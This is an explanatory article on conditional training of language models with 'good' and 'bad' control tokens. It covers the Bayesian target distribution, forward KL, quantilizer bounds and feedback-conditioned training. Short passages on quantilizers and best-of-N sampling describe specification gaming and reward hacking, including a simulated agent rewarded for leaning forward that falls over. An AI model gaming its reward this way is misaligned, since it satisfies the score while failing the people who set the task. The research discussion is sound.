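# Formal interpretations of conditional training with control tokens in language models

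## What conditional training with control tokens is

Conditional training is a method of training language models on labelled text. A program scores each piece of the training text for some property, such as rudeness, and puts a control token in front of it, "good" if the score is acceptable and "bad" if it is not. The model then trains on the labelled text in the ordinary way. To get polite text, a user has the model continue from the "good" token. The rude text stays in the training data, so the model can still learn grammar and facts from it.

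*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five training objectives that take account of human preferences, and conditional training did best overall. Formal interpretations of the method treat the control token as a condition in the sense of probability theory and specify which distribution of text a model should produce given that token.

### Definitions

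A language model is a probability distribution over text. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the usual way to get one: take a large body of text, cut it into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters), and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the predictions along the way:

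p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If a model gives "You" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, "are" 0.3 after "You", and "kind" 0.05 after "You are", then "You are kind" has probability 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0003. Training adjusts the network to lower the negative logarithm of such probabilities on real text. This value is about 3.0 for a next word with probability 0.05 and about 0.7 for one with probability 0.5. The model generates text by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it, and repeating.

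A scoring function takes a text and returns a number. It can be a trained classifier, a hand-written rule, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would rate a text. Suppose a toxicity classifier assigns the three sentences of a document probabilities of 0.0002, 0.31 and 0.0004 of being toxic. With a cut-off of 0.001, the first and third sentences get the control token "good" and the second gets "bad".

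Bayes' rule gives the probability of one thing once another is known:

p(A | B) = p(A) · p(B | A) / p(B)

Suppose 20% of the sentences in a corpus are about football, and half of those have the label "good", compared with 90% of all other sentences. The share of "good" sentences overall is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The share of football among the "good" sentences is 0.10 / 0.82, or about 12%. Asking for "good" text therefore makes football rarer, even though nobody set out to remove it.

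The last definition is a measure of mismatch between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a target p and a model q, the forward KL averages over samples from the target and the reverse KL averages over samples from the model:

forward: KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse: KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

Suppose a target puts half its probability on recipes and half on jokes, while a model produces jokes 99% of the time and recipes 1% of the time. The forward KL is about 1.61 and the reverse KL about 0.64. If the model stops producing recipes, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL rises only to 0.69. Reverse KL becomes infinite when the model produces something that the target rules out. Two training methods with the same target can therefore fail in different ways, depending on which direction of KL they minimise.

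### The procedure, step by step

Korbak and colleagues trained separate models for three aims: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows Python's official style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each training set contained 3.32 billion tokens. They used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open collection of mostly English text, for the first two aims and 1.5 million Python files from GitHub for the third.

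The first step is to split every document into segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for code. The second is to score each segment on its own and compare the score with a threshold. A segment that reaches the threshold gets "good" in front of it, and every other segment gets "bad".

| Aim | Scoring function | A segment is "good" if | Tokens blocked in sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toxic text | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | its toxicity probability is at most about 0.00056 | "good" and "bad" |
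| No personal information | Scrubadub, a detector of names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar items | the detector finds nothing | "good" and "bad" |
| Python style | pycodestyle, a style checker | the line has no violation | "bad" only |

Korbak and colleagues define the toxicity score as the negative of the toxicity probability, so it can never rise above zero, yet they list a positive threshold of 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The threshold presumably applies to the toxicity probability itself, and the table uses that interpretation. For the other two aims, the score is the negative of the number of detected items or violations per character, and the threshold is zero, so a single detection is enough for a "bad" label.

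These settings are strict. Scrubadub also looks for ordinary mentions of people, places and organisations, so a harmless sentence about Paris would count as "bad" if the detector picked up the name. The "good" token stands for any text whose score meets the threshold, which can be quite different from what a person would call good.

In the third step, the model trains on the labelled document, which is now a single sequence with a control token before each segment. Training uses next-token prediction on the whole sequence, including the control tokens. The model therefore learns what text tends to follow each label and which label is likely to come next, given the document so far.

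Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of the sentences without a token. They measured general ability by comparing their models with GPT-3, a much larger model whose output has no control tokens, and they suspected that such text differed too much from the training data when every training sentence had a token. Leaving out some tokens slightly improved the results of the comparison and barely reduced alignment.

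The comparison with GPT-3 is itself a forward KL. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from GPT-3, put "good" in front of each, and averaged the difference between the log-probabilities that GPT-3 and their own model gave to it. For code, they replaced GPT-3 with a version of Codex, a programming model. The estimate requires samples from the target but only probabilities from their own model.

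In the fourth step, generation, the model receives the document separator followed by "good" and continues from there. Because it has also learned to predict labels, it might generate "bad" and then continue with text that fits that label. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of certain control tokens to zero. For toxicity and personal information, they blocked both tokens, so the initial "good" applied to the whole sample. For Python, they blocked only "bad", so the model could generate "good" before each new line, and they deleted those tokens afterwards.

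The scored samples were also drawn from an altered version of the model's distribution. Sampling used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, and top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Anyone making a formal claim about the distribution the model samples from has to state whether the claim covers such adjustments.

The same procedure can start from an existing model. This requires adding the two new tokens to the model's vocabulary. Korbak and colleagues initialized each one's representation to the average of all other tokens' representations, plus a little noise. Performance still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of finetuning before it recovered.

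### Where the method came from

Researchers were conditioning neural text generators on stated properties well before this. *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (Ficler and Goldberg, 2017) trained a model on about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews, each with six labels: sentiment, topic, length, and whether the sentence was professional, personal or descriptive. The labels came from the review website's data or from rough rules, such as counting a sentence as descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives. The model received the labels as a list of numbers at every word, whereas a control token would appear once in the text.

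Ficler and Goldberg tested their conditioned model's predictions by perplexity, for which lower is better. It scored 23.3 with the correct labels, while a model without labels scored 24.4. Swapping the personal label for its opposite raised the conditioned model's perplexity to 27.5, but swapping positive and negative sentiment raised it only to 24.3, so the model relied far more on the personal label than on the sentiment label. Ficler and Goldberg also trained ordinary models on only the sentences that fitted a given set of labels. These did better than the conditioned model as long as plenty of sentences fitted. With more labels, there was less text for each combination, and the conditioned model did better because it could learn from all the data.

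Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, moved the label into the text by starting every training sequence with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters and trained on 140 gigabytes of text. Keskar and colleagues wrote the model as p(x | c), the probability of a text given its code, and the formal interpretations still use this notation. Most of their codes state where a text came from. Some also include details such as the star rating of a product review, but these details came with the text too. Korbak and colleagues instead used a scoring function to label text after it was written. They labelled single segments because that worked substantially better for them than labelling whole documents.

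A parallel line of work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed using rewards as inputs instead of predicting them. For any stretch of its own history, the system records how much reward it collected and how long that took. It then trains to reproduce the actions it took, given that reward and time as a command. A history of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples. A user can later issue commands of the same form, such as one for a lot of reward in a short time, and can request more reward than the system has ever obtained.

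*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea with a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Its training sequences repeat three items: the reward still to come, the current state, and the action. To run the model, the user enters the total reward they want, lets the model choose an action, subtracts the reward it earned, and repeats. In the paper's illustration, a model trained on random walks through a graph finds shortest paths when asked for the highest possible reward. Korbak and colleagues note that their own method is similar, with "good" in place of a high reward. Such methods are called return-conditioned supervised learning.

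### Uses since 2023

Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. Korbak and colleagues mention that the PaLM 2 team got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the training text. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, reports that Google scored toxicity with Perspective API, a comment-moderation tool, but gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the method. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) tests a variant that states each sample's toxicity in plain language or as a raw score. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, released open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters finetuned on text preceded by descriptive tags and a short synopsis.

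In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used only a "bad" token. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in which a tag for potentially unsafe content appears at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text gets no tag, so there is no "good" token to put in the prompt. During generation, their search procedure keeps several candidate continuations, checks how probable the tag is as the next token of each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. They thus use the model's own estimate of the tag to detect unsafe text and steer generation, whereas Korbak and colleagues steer it with the prompt.

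After further finetuning on harmless data, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time when the tag was used in pretraining, and about 30% when it was added only at the instruction-tuning stage. The tag alone may not explain this gap, because the 8% is close to the main result for the full recipe, which also includes rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found that for ordinary generation it was best to introduce the whole set of measures in the middle of pretraining, while for the tag-avoiding search it was best to introduce them at the very beginning.

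More recent work uses the labels to improve ability as well as safety. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade documents on a five-step scale from low to high, then puts the grade in front of each document as ordinary text. Grading only the mathematics and code data for a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch raised its average score on a set of benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, the labelled model performed about as well as an ordinarily trained one when run without a label, so most of the gain came from including a grade in the prompt. In robotics, π*0.6 (2025) conditions a robot's actions on a binary label for whether an action turned out better than expected. *DistAL* (2026) writes the label as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and sets the threshold so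 that 30% of the labels are positive.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, replace the two tokens with 844 features of meaning, which users can ask the model to express or avoid. The model receives these features through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. They explain the purpose of a label using a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over both sources, weighted by how probable each one is. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can make Reddit the more probable source. A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to infer it, and predicts for that source alone.

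It is harder to picture what the model predicts when the prompt starts with "good" instead of "Wikipedia". Wikipedia exists as a body of text that people wrote, whereas the "good" text consists of individual sentences that a scoring function selected from the corpus, using a threshold somebody chose. A model prompted with "good" might produce the best-scoring text it can, or it might produce a fair sample of everything that passed, including mediocre sentences. The formal interpretations are accounts of which distribution the model samples from.

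## The target distribution: base text reweighted by the score

One can think of a labelled corpus as the result of two draws. The first draw picks a text x from the prior, with probability p(x). The second picks its label: the scoring function gives the text "good" with probability p(good | x), the label likelihood, and "bad" otherwise. The probability of getting both a particular text and the "good" label is the product of the two:

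p(x, good) = p(x) · p(good | x)

Summing this over all texts gives the acceptance mass Z, the share of the prior that gets the "good" label:

Z = Σ p(x) · p(good | x)

Among the "good" texts, each text's share is its own product divided by that sum:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / Z

This is Bayes' rule applied to single texts instead of to football sentences as a group. The result is the target distribution, which is called a posterior, meaning the prior updated to account for the label.

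In the last chapter of his thesis, Korbak writes that conditional training "has a natural interpretation as conditioning on human preferences". The prior is the empirical distribution of internet text, the scorer provides the label likelihood, and training approximates the posterior directly. One can sample from this posterior without a model by drawing texts from the corpus at random and discarding those labelled "bad". A model that matched the empirical distribution perfectly would only reproduce texts from its corpus, so for the interpretation to cover new text, the prior p(x) has to stand for the wider distribution from which the corpus is a sample.

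### Hard and graded labels

Suppose a company's archive contains only four different replies to angry customers, some much more common than others. To label a reply, the company picks a rater at random and asks whether the reply is polite. The label likelihood is the share of raters who would call it polite.

| Reply | Prior | Label likelihood | Product | Target, graded label | Target, hard threshold |
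|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Curt answer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Polite answer | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.324 | 0.75 |
| Warm apology | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.25 |

The products add up to Z = 0.37, and dividing each product by 0.37 gives the graded target. For the last column, the company instead accepts a reply only if at least three quarters of all raters call it polite. Two replies pass, and their base probabilities, 0.15 and 0.05, add up to Z = 0.2, so their target probabilities are 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 and 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

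With the graded label, the insult and the warm apology end up equally likely, because the apology is ten times as likely to get "good" but the insult was ten times as common in the archive. The most probable reply is the curt one, on which raters split evenly. The apology's probability rises only from 5% to 13.5%, although someone who takes "good" as a request for the best available reply would expect the apology every time. If the company had raters label new samples from the graded target, they would mark 61% "good", compared with 37% for the archive, so a model that matched this target perfectly could still produce a lot of text that raters reject.

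A hard threshold makes every label likelihood 0 or 1, so an accepted text gets probability p(x) / Z and a rejected text gets probability 0. In the archive, the polite answer was three times as common as the apology, and this ratio stays the same among the accepted replies. The graded label changes it to 2.4 to 1.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the hard version as an explicit target for models that write mathematical proofs. The prior is the output distribution of an existing model, and a proof checker decides what to accept. The goal is to keep the relative probabilities of correct proofs, because a harder theorem may only be provable with a rare kind of proof, which a model loses if it concentrates on the methods it uses most.

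The labels that Korbak and colleagues used are hard too, since their scorers apply a fixed cut-off to each segment. Leaving a random 1% of sentences without a token doesn't change the target. It lowers the label likelihood of every acceptable sentence from 1 to 0.99, but the factor of 0.99 cancels because it appears in both the product and Z.

Graded labels from the same toxicity classifier would give a very different target. The cut-off of 0.00056 excludes a sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.31 from the target. If a program instead labelled sentences "good" at random, with a probability of one minus their toxicity, that sentence would get the label 69% of the time, and its odds relative to a harmless sentence would fall by less than a third.

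Korbak derives a graded target in an appendix by defining the label likelihood as exp(r(x)), where the reward r is at most zero. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the label likelihood is the probability that it is inoffensive. This target is also the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β = 1. For most rewards, however, the exponential is a convention. Doubling every reward would square every likelihood, turning 0.5 into 0.25, and no observation determines which scale is right. With control tokens, the label likelihood is a frequency that one can measure by running the labelling program.

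The reweighting applies to whole texts, so it differs from blocking unwanted words as they come up. In *Constrained Decoding is Posterior Inference*, Geng considers a rule against the word "the". The label likelihood is 1 for texts without the word and 0 for all others. Geng shows that setting the probability of "the" to zero at every step produces a different distribution from the reweighted one.

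A model that writes only two words shows why. It starts with "in" or "on", each with probability 0.5. After "in", it writes "the" with probability 0.9 and "a" with probability 0.1, and after "on" these probabilities are reversed. "In a" therefore has a prior probability of 0.05 and "on a" has 0.45. If the second word must be "a", the target gives these phrases probabilities of 10% and 90%. The shortcut leaves the probabilities of the first word unchanged and only forces the second word to be "a", so each phrase gets 50%.

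To match the target, the model has to take the label into account from the first word:

p(next token | text so far, good) = p(next token | text so far) · p(good | text so far and next token) / p(good | text so far)

In the example, 10% of the texts that start with "in" are acceptable, compared with 50% of all texts. The probability of "in" therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1. Calculating this exactly for a real model would require summing over all possible continuations, which Geng considers infeasible. Conditional training avoids the sum because the network learns from texts that already carry their final label.

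### How far the target can move from the prior

A label likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the target never gives a text more than p(x) / Z. The same is true of any set of texts E, such as all texts that contain a death threat:

p(E | good) = Σ p(x) · p(good | x) / Z ≤ p(E) / Z, summing over the texts in E

In the archive, conditioning on the graded label can make a reply at most 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7, times as likely as it was. The warm apology reaches that limit because its label likelihood is 1. With the threshold, the limit is 5, and both accepted replies reach it. The word-blocking shortcut has no such limit. It raises the probability of "in a" from 0.05 to 0.5, a factor of 10, while the target distribution can raise it by a factor of at most 2.

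This bound protects best against rare events. If one text in a million from the prior contains working instructions for a weapon and half of the prior passes, at most two in a million texts from the target contain them. But the bound is useless for anything at least as common as Z. If 20% of texts have some flaw and 20% pass, every passing text could have the flaw.

For a hard threshold, there is also an exact value for the overall divergence from the prior. Every accepted text becomes 1/Z times as likely, so the logarithm in the KL formula has the same value for every sample:

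KL(target, prior) = Σ p(x | good) ln [p(x | good) / p(x)] = ln(1/Z)

For the company's threshold, KL(target, prior) is ln 5, or 1.61. For a graded label, ln(1/Z) is only an upper limit on this divergence. In the archive, the limit is 0.99 and the actual divergence is 0.33. The reverse divergence, KL(prior, target), is infinite if a hard threshold rejects anything.

Of all distributions that contain only accepted texts, the hard target is the closest to the prior, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out. The proof takes one line. Let q be any distribution over accepted texts. On those texts, the prior equals Z times the target, so:

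KL(q, prior) = KL(q, target) + ln(1/Z)

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the target. A company that sent the warm apology to everyone would also send nothing unacceptable, but its divergence from the archive would be ln 20, or 3.00.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same bound to limit the harm an AI agent can do. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor wanted an alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent, tasked with making money on the stock market, might crash the market if its utility function didn't account for crashes. Taylor's quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution could weight actions by how likely a human is to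 take them. The expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution at q = 0.1, and at most 100 times at q = 0.01.

A hard threshold on text amounts to a quantilizer with q = Z, in which texts are the actions and the prior is the base distribution. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to score, the argument is the same as before:

Σ p(x | good) · c(x) ≤ (1/Z) · Σ p(x) · c(x)

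In practice, Taylor sets q beforehand, whereas Korbak and colleagues set a score, so Z depends on the corpus. DistAL uses Taylor's approach and makes 30% of its labels positive, which gives a limit of about 3.3.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under this kind of limit. A graded label does worse than a quantilizer. At the limit of 1 / 0.37, a quantilizer would use all the apologies and polite answers, which make up 20% of the archive, and enough curt answers to make up another 17%. Raters would call 69% of its replies polite, compared with 61% for the graded target.

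*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey divides true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer gives to the system, and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k over human demonstrations, it averages at least −k/q under a quantilizer.

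If the implicit reward can be positive, good demonstrations may offset seriously harmful ones in the average. Suppose half of the demonstrations do 10 units of unscored good and the other half do 10 units of unscored harm. The average is zero, so k is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select exactly the harmful half. When the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitating all the demonstrations keeps a guarantee. Similarly, if the most useful answers in a text corpus tend to be blunt, a politeness threshold could remove many of them.

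Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations. They outperformed agents that maximised the explicit reward, one of which was rewarded for leaning forward and fell over instead of walking. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that such systems learn from a sample of demonstrations and only approximate the ideal quantilizer, so their performance can fall below the guarantee.

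Repetition also weakens the bound. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. At q = 0.1, each action becomes at most 10 times as likely, but two independent choices can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as likely. For text, the factor 1/Z applies only to a single draw of whatever unit carries the label.

Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, has a similar limit, since no answer can become more than N times as likely as before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still treats the method as vulnerable to reward hacking (selecting answers that score high but aren't good) when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. It proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of atypical answers, instead of limiting how far the selected answers may depart from the model's usual output.

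### What the update is about

This derivation is Bayesian in a narrower sense than the word may suggest. The unknown quantity is the text, and conditioning on the label changes the distribution over texts while the label likelihood stays fixed.

Conditional training adjusts a single network by ordinary gradient descent. A Bayesian treatment would instead assign a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights and revise those probabilities with each training example.

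Whoever runs the model enters "good" as a request, without having observed anything new about human preferences, so the update also does not concern hypotheses about what people value. If the classifier mistakes a dialect for rudeness, conditioning on "good" will not correct the mistake.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes an update on the hypothesis that an answer a model has already given is correct. Several imperfect verifiers score the answer. The update multiplies the prior probability of a correct answer by the probability of each verifier's score given a correct answer, does the same for an incorrect answer, and normalises. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and two verifiers each approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. If both approve an answer, the probability that it is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.32 / (0.32 +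 0.08) = 0.8. Their approval is evidence here because they might have rejected the answer.

Korbak acknowledges that a single score may not represent what people want. In two studies the thesis cites, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. Korbak suggests embracing moral uncertainty and averaging over several world-views when giving a model its training signal. In the formula, this would replace the label likelihood with a weighted average of the likelihoods under each view.

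That would give a well-defined target, but the "good" label still wouldn't indicate which view is right. Suppose two views have equal weight, and 80% of all text passes under one but only 20% under the other. Then 80% of the "good" labels come from the more permissive view. Giving the two views equal influence on the target would require correcting for their different acceptance rates.

### Alignment in successive stages

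Korbak draws two broader arguments from this picture. The first is for staying close to the prior, even though internet text is full of human biases. Having the right reward function might justify moving away from that text, but Korbak argues that nobody will ever be certain of having it, because human preferences are hard to specify and models find unexpected ways to score highly. Human text carries a lot of implicit information about preferences, so staying close to it could keep a model's behaviour understandable and rule out actions that would be unthinkable for a human.

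The 1/Z limit makes part of this argument precise, since it keeps very rare kinds of text rare. It does not reduce common human failings, such as the insults that make up half of the company's archive, and only the scoring function can lower their share.

The second argument is that alignment is a continual process, because people find out what they want from a model partly by training reward models and attacking models that are already partly aligned. Korbak compares the methods to layers of a wedding cake, with each stage using "today's posterior as tomorrow's prior". Pretraining with feedback provides the prior for supervised finetuning, finetuning provides the prior for prompting, and these in turn provide priors for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

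For two labels, the exact rule is:

p(x | good₁, good₂) ∝ p(x) · p(good₁ | x) · p(good₂ | x, good₁)

The last factor is the probability of the second label given both the text and the first label. We can replace it with p(good₂ | x), and so multiply the evidence from the two stages, only if the two labels are conditionally independent given the text. Korbak leaves this condition unstated.

Suppose the company asks a second rater, again picked at random, about each reply. This satisfies the condition, so the likelihoods of two approvals are 0.01, 0.25, 0.64 and 1, and the target becomes 0.022, 0.332, 0.425 and 0.221. If the second stage instead reuses the first rater's verdict, it adds no evidence. The correct target is then still the earlier one, and multiplying would count the same opinion twice. In an intermediate case, one person judges a reply first for politeness and later for helpfulness.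 A lenient person will tend to approve it both times, so multiplying the two average approval rates will underestimate how often this happens.

Automatic scorers with a fixed threshold trivially meet the condition that their labels be independent given the text, because the text determines both labels. Two such stages keep only the texts that pass both tests, so applying the same test twice has the same effect as applying it once. Multiplying the scores of the verifiers in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* requires a different condition, that the scores be independent given only whether the answer is correct. Two verifiers that both favour long answers would violate this condition, even if each is deterministic.

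Valid updates can also weaken the protection that the prior offers. If half of the prior passes the first stage and a tenth of that passes the second, the combined acceptance mass is 0.05. The maximum factor by which any event's probability can increase relative to the original text then rises from 2 to 20. Korbak presents the layers as successive defences and the human prior as a constraint, but these advantages conflict whenever a new layer is selective, because stricter selection allows the result to depart further from human text.

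Some of the stages are not updates of this form. Reweighting can only redistribute probability among texts that the previous stage could already produce. Supervised finetuning on newly written demonstrations adds text from another source, and with enough training the model will imitate that source regardless of which texts the earlier stages made likely. As Korbak observes, prompting is conditioning by definition, but it conditions on the words of the prompt rather than on a judgement about the finished text.

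An experiment by Korbak and colleagues compares two routes to the same target. They took models that had trained in the ordinary way on 50% or 90% of the training text and switched them to conditional training for the rest, with the same scorer and the same order of data. On the personal-information task, the model with labels from the start produced 0.0013 detected items per character. The figure was 0.0018 after the switch at the halfway point and 0.0023 after the later switch. (The paper gives the later switch as 3.3 billion tokens of finetuning, but its description of the set-up puts it at 300 million.)

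The gap was wider when a second language model wrote prompts designed to elicit personal information and improved them over repeated rounds. The model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds to reach a score that a finetuned model reached after one. The finetuned models had seen less labelled text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of introducing labels earlier from the effect of training on more labelled text. Korbak and colleagues stress the amount of feedback.

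All three models also fell short of the target, under which the score would be close to zero. The best model still produced about one detected item per 770 characters.

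## How next-token training approximates the target distribution

Bayes' rule and the labelling program determine the target distribution, which does not depend on the model being trained. Next-token training moves the model towards this target because the average loss on labelled text equals the forward KL divergence from the target to the model, plus a constant.

### From prediction loss to forward KL

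Let q(x | c) be the probability that the model gives to text x after control token c. The loss on one labelled text is −ln q(x | c), the sum of its next-token losses. In the labelled corpus, each label c has a frequency p(c), and the texts with that label follow p(x | c). The average loss is therefore:

L = − Σ p(c) Σ p(x | c) ln q(x | c)

The outer sum runs over labels and the inner one over texts. Adding and subtracting ln p(x | c) splits the loss into two parts:

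L = Σ p(c) · KL(p(x | c), q(x | c)) + H

H is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because a label doesn't fully determine the text. H doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower only the first part, the forward KL averaged over labels. This KL reaches zero when q(x | c) equals p(x | c) for every label in the corpus, and for the "good" token, p(x | c) is the target distribution. Predicting the control tokens adds a separate loss, −ln q(c), which teaches the model how common each label is and leaves the optimum for the text unchanged.

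For the company's archive with graded labels, a perfect model has a loss of 0.93 per reply. A model that ignores the label and reproduces the archive has a loss of 1.14. The "good" label contributes 0.12 of the 0.21 difference, and the "bad" label contributes 0.09. Nobody knows H, the loss of a perfect model, for a real corpus, so the loss can show which of two models is closer to the target on average, but not how far either one is from it.

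### Conditioning on feedback in words

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, carried out this derivation for written comments such as "correct but long-winded". An existing model, the reference model, answers a prompt, and a reviewer comments on the answer. The new model then trains to produce the answer from the prompt and the comment, with the comment placed first between two special tokens. Luo and colleagues call the result a feedback-conditional policy. Its target has the familiar form:

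p(answer | prompt, comment) ∝ p(answer | prompt) · p(comment | prompt, answer)

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much they compress feedback. It places this kind of training, which keeps the whole comment, at one end and methods that reduce a judgement to a single number at the other.

Minimising the reverse KL to this target is equivalent to maximising a reward, but it requires the probability that a reviewer would make a given comment, which reviewers do not provide. Minimising the forward KL requires only samples from the target. For positive comments alone, Luo and colleagues would have had to sort the answers with a filter or a detailed rubric. They avoided this by averaging the forward KL over all comments. Drawing a comment at its natural frequency and then an answer that fits it gives the same distribution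 of pairs as drawing an answer from the reference model and then asking for a comment. The second procedure is easy, and training on the resulting pairs is ordinary maximum likelihood.

Luo and colleagues add that using the natural frequencies of comments is only a convenience. Any other mix would have the same optimum for the comments it contains. A comment that never occurs has zero weight in the loss, so what the model would write after it doesn't affect the loss. They expect the model's general knowledge of language to carry over to new comments, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the derivation.

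Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, using 251,000 maths problems and a separate set of general reasoning questions. The model generated eight answers to each problem. They dropped every problem on which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each of the others. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments after comparing the final answer with the correct one.

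The two baselines were rejection-sampling finetuning, which trains only on correct answers, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards an answer based on how it compares with other answers to the same problem. An extra comparison was critique finetuning, which trains a model to write the comment given the answer. The scores are average percentage accuracies over five maths benchmarks and three general ones.

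| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Conditioning on comments | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Critique finetuning | 9.1 | not reported |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Conditioning on comments, then repeated rounds on new answers | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On a fixed set of answers, conditioning did slightly worse than keeping only the correct ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to noise in the unfiltered data. With repeated rounds, conditioning matched reinforcement learning. In tests of the repeated-round version, replacing the reviewer's comments with casual ones, like those an ordinary user might write, lowered the maths average from 35.3 to 32.8.

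The comment strongly affected the answers. On the MATH500 maths benchmark, accuracy was 68.5% after an entirely positive comment and 17.1% after an entirely negative one, compared with 63.8% for the base model. A comment mentioning superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. The standard instruction-trained version of Qwen scored between 76.2% and 77.5% whichever comment its prompt told it to expect.

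The exact target would score far above 68.5%. GPT-5-nano had the correct final answers, so the answers it marked as correct were almost always correct. On any problem that the reference model sometimes solves, almost all of the target distribution given entirely positive feedback is therefore on correct answers. To sample from that distribution on a new problem, the trained model would have to work out which answers are correct. It scored about five points higher than the base model, so most of the gap to the target remained.

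Selecting one right and one wrong answer per problem also changed the target distribution. Suppose the reference model solves a problem one time in eight, and the reviewer calls 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones "clear". Then 22% of the model's "clear" answers are right, compared with 67% in a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The freedom to change the mix of comments doesn't extend to this selection, which changes the mix of answers that receive each comment.

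### What the derivation assumes

The model needs enough text for each label, because the formula averages over the whole distribution while training uses a finite sample. If only a few hundred texts have a label, a large network can memorise them. Its loss on those texts will then approach zero, even though it gets no closer to the target distribution on new text.

The approximation also assumes that the network can represent the target. Suppose a corpus contains quiz questions with answers, and correct answers are labelled "good". A network that cannot distinguish the correct answer from nine others cannot give it a probability of 1. The forward KL is lowest when each of the ten answers gets a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of ln 10, or 2.30. Putting 0.91 on one guess and 0.01 on each of the others would raise the average loss to 4.15. Training therefore favours spreading the probability,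 so 90% of the answers sampled after "good" will be wrong. Every hard threshold also violates the assumption slightly, because the target gives rejected text a probability of exactly zero, while a standard language model gives every text at least a tiny probability.

Optimisation also has to succeed, because a network that can represent the target may still be far from it when training stops. In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, the scores of models trained with control tokens were still improving at the end of training, with no clear sign of levelling off.

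The labelling rule has to stay the same throughout. If a team replaces its toxicity classifier halfway through a corpus, the label likelihood becomes an average of the two classifiers' likelihoods. For example, if the old classifier accepts quoted insults and the new one rejects them, quoted insults are labelled "good" half the time, and the model will still produce them at a reduced rate. The rule can also change between training and testing. Korbak and colleagues scored individual sentences for training but whole generated samples for testing, so their toxicity results measure a slightly different property from the one the token represents.

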